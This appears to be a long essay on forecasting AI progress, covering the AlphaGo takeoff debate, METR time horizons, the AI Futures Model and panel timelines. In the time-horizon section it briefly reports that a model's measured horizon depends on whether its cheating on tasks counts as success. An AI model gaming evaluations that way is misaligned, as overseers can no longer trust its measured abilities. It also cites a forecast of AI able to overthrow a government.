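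In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky takes AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. He argues that if AI were limited by its need for accumulated human knowledge, a program built without centuries of Go theory should have played worse, but it played better. He adds that a single laboratory pulled far ahead of everyone else with a simple design, and that Go programs went from losing to professionals to being far beyond them in about two years, without any self-improving AI. He grants that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo isn't a general AI.

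The rating of the best version of AlphaGo rose from 3,144 in October 2015 to 5,185 two years later, which supports the part of Yudkowsky's argument about speed. The ratings don't show that discarding human knowledge made the program stronger, since AlphaGo Master also became superhuman after starting from human games. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that a program can do without human Go knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero proved. The argument wasn't a successful prediction, however, and Yudkowsky admits that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

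Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of tools. For him, the question was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy, and success at one task is little evidence that it could.

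AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. StarCraft required far more complex methods than Go, but later agents learned two other games with hidden information, Stratego and Generals.io, using much simpler methods, so such games don't always need that complexity.

Language models seem to be evidence against both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. The models' breadth comes largely from one general method, next-word prediction, which fits poorly with Hanson's claim that broad ability needs many separate tools. But that method works by absorbing an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge Yudkowsky had treated as dispensable.

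### Was Go ahead of its trend?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later argued that progress is gradual in a long exchange with Yudkowsky. He said AlphaGo looks less sudden when compared with the earlier trend, especially after accounting for how much more computing power DeepMind used.

There is good evidence that computing matters this much. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that improvement in areas including Go was mostly incremental, and that better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes at least half of the progress in chess and Go to computing power. Brundage notes that extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional level. With one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the Go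 program Crazy Stone. The largest version used 280 GPUs.

Hardware doesn't explain AlphaGo Zero nearly as well. It played on 4 TPUs, compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee, and was rated more than 1,400 points higher. Christiano did the arithmetic during the exchange:

1. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year.
2. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at that rate.
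3. It took five years, so Go was 11 years ahead of schedule.
4. Faster hardware during play accounts for at least two of those years, and ratings from self-play tend to exaggerate gains at the top.

His final best guess was about ten years ahead of the trend, twice his first estimate. By his own numbers, Go did not stay on its trend, even with some allowance for computing. Yudkowsky suspected that people could always find a measure that makes progress look smooth in hindsight. Christiano answered that this graph of Go progress dated from before AlphaGo.

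Christiano's better argument is that few people had worked on Go, so a large, well-funded team could make many years' progress at once. Chess tests this, because programmers had worked on it for decades and AlphaZero used the same algorithm for both games. By AI Impacts' figures, the best chess program gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until 2020. The later trend gives a rating of roughly 3,420 for 2017. AlphaZero's rating was just under 3,500, less than two years ahead of the trend. These ratings come from different sources and may not match exactly, but the lead is much smaller than the ten years in Go.

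The game-playing record suggests that a new method brings a bigger jump where less effort had been made before. Christiano expects AI to improve in modest steps, as chess did, because companies already compete hard to improve it. Yudkowsky thinks some inventions work only once the last piece is in place. He also thinks progress that looks smooth on a graph can still feel sudden, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society.

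Forecasters who take computing into account must also predict how much companies will spend on it. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) cites an OpenAI estimate that the computing used in the largest AI experiments had been doubling every 3.5 months. By that estimate, AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much computing as the largest experiment six years earlier, an increase that nobody could have inferred from a graph of Go ratings.

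### From games to other work

People remember chess, Go and poker because AI won. Angry Birds gets less attention, although the researchers in the 2016 survey expected AI to win at it before any other game. Researchers also tend to choose games that run fast on a computer and have clear scores, which suit self-play. A forecaster who treats the famous victories as typical will therefore expect too much of AI on tasks without those advantages.

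Brundage's forecasts for 2017 show that average Atari scores were a poor guide to results on the hardest game, Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Brundage correctly predicted the range of average scores, but gave a 70% chance to superhuman play at Montezuma's Revenge and to impressive transfer of skills between tasks. Neither happened that year.

The distance from beginner to expert also varies between tasks. In chess it is about 2,100 Elo points. If a beginner and the best human were only 300 points apart at another task, a program improving at the pace of early chess programs would cross the gap in seven years, instead of the 49 needed for 2,100 points. Brundage suspects that human players span a fairly small part of the possible range of skill at Go, and found that Atari programs were near human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. Nobody has a scale for measuring this distance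 in a job such as running a company.

A larger gap in the record is that each program competed in the same kind of environment it had trained in. It could practise as often as its hardware allowed, and the same rules scored its practice and its matches. Forecasters therefore can't tell from the ratings how much more slowly an agent would learn if it had to work with patients or customers, or how well skills learned in a simulator would carry over to the real world.

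The survey question about learning Go from only as many games as a human plays comes closest to testing the first of these. The question's estimate was that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first training run, nearly a hundred times as many.

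## How forecasters now date superhuman AI

Most forecasts are about when AI of any kind will reach some level of ability, and they include RL as one of several sources of progress. Hardly any are about when an agent that learns mainly from its own experience will surpass people. The more common forecasts can still depend heavily on RL. A trend in AI performance on software tasks includes whatever RL has contributed so far, and anyone modeling automated AI research has to assume that the automated researchers can get the data they need.

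Learning from experience could contribute to several of the four routes to superintelligence that Genewein lists. It could be a new technical paradigm, supply data for larger models, help agents coordinate, or help them improve AI. Genewein describes the routes as compounding, which makes it hard to forecast a date for any one of them alone.

People who build such agents have mostly given timelines for the next research steps. Sutton's and Javed's hopes for the next decade, for example, are about their learning methods and how little power their agents will need, not about when those agents would surpass people.

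### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simplest method is to extend a trend, and the usual choice is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs AI models on the same tasks. It fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 64-hour one. The 80% horizon is then a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, so forecasters have to state which one they mean.

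In a January update, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days since 2023. These two rates are natural slow and fast cases for a forecast. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours.

The starting point is harder to choose. In May, METR estimated the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes. METR's later estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon depends on whether cheating counts as failure or success. The table assumes that the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon, and counts from July 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

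| Starting figure | Doublings to reach one month | Date if fast | Date if slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 5.8 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 11.3 hours at 50% success, cheating counts as failure | 3.9 | November 2027 | August 2028 |
| Over 270 hours at 50% success, cheating counts as success | None | Already passed | Already passed |

The two doubling times give dates about a year apart. How cheating is treated changes the date more, because one option implies that the milestone has already been reached. METR trusted neither figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

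The test also has few hard tasks left. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February progress report (2026), and METR acknowledged that even the updated set has relatively few that the latest models can't do. A horizon of several weeks is therefore an extrapolation from much shorter tasks. A one-month horizon also wouldn't make an AI superhuman, because the AI would complete about half of the month-long tasks that a skilled person can do, and the best people would presumably complete more.

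Programs can check most of these tasks, as they can most of the problems used in RL on language models. RL should therefore raise time horizons more than it raises ability at work that is hard to score. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) looked back at an argument that a large scale-up of RL might already have pushed the 50% horizon to eight hours, which hadn't happened. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. The growth of RL therefore coincided with faster progress but no sudden jump, and we can't tell from these figures how much of the speedup came from RL and how much from other improvements developers made at the same time.

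If Ord is right about how much computing RL needs, this trend should slow once RL takes up a large share of computing. Progress sped up in 2026 instead, though developers may have found gains elsewhere.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

A trend line doesn't show what happens when AI starts doing AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, built a model for this and released it in December 2025. The AI Futures Model goes through roughly these steps:

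1. Computing power and research raise the "effective compute" behind the leading AI. This is the computing it would take to train an equally capable AI with a fixed set of methods, so a more efficient algorithm counts as extra computing.
2. At some level of effective compute, AI becomes an Automated Coder. A leading company would then rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. (The group's earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder", was somewhat stronger.)
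3. AI also gains research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. It becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.
4. Automated research improves AI, which improves the automated researchers. If these gains outrun the growing difficulty of finding new improvements, progress accelerates and leads to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

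TED-AI would already count as superintelligent, although the group also forecasts a more advanced superintelligence beyond it.

The forecast depends heavily on how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The first version estimated this from time horizons. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, saw "huge weaknesses" in that approach, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any does. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and another, which they prefer, based on coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers.

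They also gave a simple version that readers can work out by hand. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The date would move to early 2029 if the current uplift were only 1.3, and to early 2030 if the doubling time were ten months. So the growth rate matters more than today's level, and it is hard to measure. Lifland and colleagues based it partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time than those answers imply, partly out of deference to other researchers.

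This model doesn't represent RL or experience separately. It implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland guessed that modelling data properly would make the forecast dates a bit later, at least if AI companies can't rely fully on synthetic data. The effect could be much larger for the last step, because TED-AI would have to master fields where useful experience takes years to collect.

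### The November revision

In November 2026, METR reported on three months its researchers had spent inside Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate would not surprise them. They guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. They therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched this speedup, in which the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the dates were later, because progress in those futures accelerated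 less sharply than in most of the futures they had first kept.

The forecasters checked the result against simpler methods. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, and an extrapolation of the labour uplift that employees reported gave mid-2028. All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

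Updating a forecast by keeping only the futures that fit the evidence is reasonable, but when so few fit, they may do so for the wrong reasons. The group looked for errors in its model and reached no strong conclusions.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt what people were inferring from them. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that faster AI research is evidence for a Superhuman AI Researcher, but not for the step from there to TED-AI. Many people who expect that step to be slow already think the bottleneck will be data from outside AI research, which METR didn't study. This objection seems right, and it is the one closest to the dispute about experience. An automated researcher might invent a better learning algorithm in a week, but an agent using it to learn medicine would still have to wait to see whether patients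 recovered.

Tadepalli also questions how much of Anthropic's speedup came from AI. If the computing available for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would make progress about 1.24 times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. By Tadepalli's calculation, even a sevenfold speedup would imply that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI's researchers gave more modest answers when asked what they would trade for frontier AI, which imply an overall speedup of only 1.10 to 1.12 times.

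Multiplying Tadepalli's figures, 1.24 and 1.12, gives about 1.4, which is near the bottom of METR's range and well below its central estimate of 2. Tadepalli expects AI's true contribution to be larger than the OpenAI answers suggest, so the figures leave much unexplained. A forecast of 2027 depends on an uncertain estimate of what caused a recent speedup at one company.

Google DeepMind's return to the front with Gemini 4 is weaker evidence for the same view. Its public models caught up even though its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than like what METR described at Anthropic. But the companies' unreleased models may be further apart than their public ones.

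Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, falls in between. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

### Panels and the wording of questions

Larger groups of forecasters give much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it comes this century. The institute polled them in April and May 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic and the autumn's mathematical results.

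The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. Forecasters gave the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, then the year they would expect this if it happened.

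The median expert put the chance of AGI this century at 80%. Assuming it does come this century, the experts' medians were a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 40% (0.8 × 0.5). For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance assuming AGI comes this century must reach 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). If that chance rises in a straight line between the two dates, it does so in about 2057.

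Questions about what a panel will agree on are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised a report on an earlier round of the same project after criticism of how it had presented one such question.

The panel also expected the time-horizon trend to slow sharply. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. At METR's two doubling times, it would reach eight hours in March or August 2027. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028, and the median member of the public in 2037. All three groups expected a horizon of between 3 and 4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, Mythos reached 3.1 hours.

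Small changes in wording can move answers by decades. In the 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at every task within 45 years, but expected the automation of every job to take around 120 years. The two dates should be close, since a machine that does every task better could do every job. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a 2020 question about "weakly general" AI required a single system to pass several tests. One was to explore all 24 rooms of the game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play, so the answer depended partly on how quickly AI could learn from experience. Other platforms' questions about "AGI" may not require fast learning.

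The forecasting company FutureSearch tried to compare when individual forecasters expect AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. It admits that this definition fits some of their forecasts only loosely. Nearly all the forecasters who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, but everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

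More forecasts followed in November. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows progress. The forecast is striking because he had long argued that AI would improve in modest steps. Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil compared their views in a conversation, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had also changed his forecast, as he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026).

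| Forecaster | What AI has to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, within the cost limit | 2050, if this century |
| Superforecasters, same poll | The same | 2047, if this century |
| Lifland and colleagues | Replace all of an AI company's human researchers | Probably in 2027 |
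| Lifland and colleagues | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Be powerful enough to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Kokotajlo | Be more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Automate all work | 2040 |
| Patel | Match the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |

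Differences in how the milestones are worded explain only some of the spread. The panel's milestone, beating a 90th-percentile professional, is easier than the AI Futures Project's, beating the top experts, yet the panel dates it about twenty years later. The panel's cost limit and its need for majority agreement could account for a few of those years. The rest is mostly disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and perhaps about how much forecasters should change their minds after the second half of 2026.

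Some forecasts also leave out political decisions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. If governments or companies slowed or stopped development, the AI Futures Project's dates could turn out wrong even if its view of the technology was right.

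### The missing ability to learn on the job

Patel used to be one of the best-known sceptics of short timelines. In December 2025, he took AI companies' heavy spending on training environments as a sign that human-like learning was not close. The companies were paying for a great many of these environments, in which models could practise particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in a spreadsheet. People don't have to rehearse every program they might need, because they can learn on the job. If AI were about to learn that way too, training it on all these skills in advance would waste money.

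The spending is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that can use spreadsheets earns money this year, so the training may pay for itself even if a much better learner arrives in three years. An AI company can also train a model once and run as many copies as it has hardware for, whereas every human accountant has to learn the job separately.

Agents with fixed weights can already learn some unfamiliar things too, as their ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. That answers only part of Patel's point, because those environments take hours at most, while a job takes months to learn.

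The most important reply for forecasts is that AI might not need to learn like a person to do AI research. Models trained one skill at a time, though expensive, could become good enough at research to find a way for AI to learn like a person. Patel now accepts something like this. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. After seeing AI's progress in fields where a program can check the answers, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects automated research to then produce so much progress in a single year that AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030.

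Patel still holds his original premise. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that models still lack basic learning abilities, that this limits their productivity, and that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. But he has changed his estimate of how soon AI will overcome this limitation.

His new argument depends on AI research being similar enough to mathematics, and the evidence for this similarity is mixed. The agents in Epoch AI's experiment failed to invent a good training method, which counts against it. METR's estimate for Anthropic supports it, though the estimate mostly concerns AI that works alongside human researchers rather than AI that chooses the research direction alone.

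### Forecasts about learning new games

A few forecasts test learning from experience directly. In mid-January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted whether AI would do ten tasks that year, an easier one and a harder one in each of five areas. Cotra gave the easier tasks about an 80% chance and the harder ones about 20%, and scored the predictions on August 13 for the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026).

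Game play was the area most relevant to learning from experience. Cotra chose it to measure how much an agent can improve over several hours of trial and error, without software built for that game. The easier task was to match an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon or a game of similar difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra considers close to a child's time.

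Cotra thinks it would be fairest to compare how much computing the child and the model each need. Her rough figures are 10¹⁵ operations a second for a child's brain and 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token for a leading model. At those rates, the child's brain does as much computing in fifty hours as the model does in processing about 450 million tokens, and Cotra judged the model to be significantly more efficient. But the estimate for the brain is very uncertain. Pokémon is also an old and popular game, so a model has probably read a lot about it, and its success reflects memory as well as learning.

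The harder task was designed to reduce that advantage. An agent had to win at Slay the Spire 2, a newer card game, about as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice. It could have a similar amount of practice, but no guides to the game in its training data and no special fine-tuning or software. No agent had done it by August. The best documented attempt won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a setting two levels higher, even with software built for the game. But that agent probably didn't get 50 hours of practice, and Cotra guessed that practice would have helped but not made it as good as a top player.

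So as of August, Cotra was right to consider this unlikely, though the year wasn't over and nobody had run quite the right test. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose rapidly afterwards, so the August result is a poor guide to what agents could do in December.

Erdil expects AI to become able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, in 2027, but his median date for full automation is 2040. He evidently doesn't think general skill at video games means AI will soon be able to do everything else, and the history of game-playing programs gives some support to that view.

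In the other areas Cotra assessed, AI was well ahead of the predictions in mathematics and a bit ahead in game play and game design. It was roughly on track in video and logistics, and no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish. Overall, Cotra thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted. One explanation Cotra offers is that tasks that are easy to specify in a forecast also tend to be easier for AI.

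### Do errors on benchmarks carry over?

The most complete recent scoring of AI forecasts is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), which compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

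| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
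| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, but gave only a 7% chance that it would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight.

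Many of these misses have the same cause. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. When the new trend continued, many turned out too low. Todd also says he misread low scores. He thinks progress follows a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark can look stuck when it is halfway to being solved.

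Correcting the experts' date for AGI by the size of these errors has little justification, and the result depends on whose error is used. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it reached 94% in about a quarter of the time he had allowed. Shortening the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 by the same factor gives 2032. Using the middle of Cotra's range, in which milestones arrive 40% faster, gives 2043, eleven years later. Cotra declined to raise the probabilities of more extreme milestones mechanically, partly because the tasks AI had managed early were the kind that suits it.

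In Todd's scoring, forecasts missed by the most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and RL works best. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Researchers in the 2016 survey expected robotics to progress faster than it did. A forecaster whose dates for mathematical proofs were far too late may therefore be about right, or even too early, on work with slow or unclear feedback.

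The errors are more likely to carry over to AI research, because much of it is writing code and running measurable experiments. They would then matter indirectly for everything else if automated researchers found ways for agents to learn from less experience. Todd's scoring can't test that, because none of the forecasts he scored in the table required an agent to learn a job by doing it.
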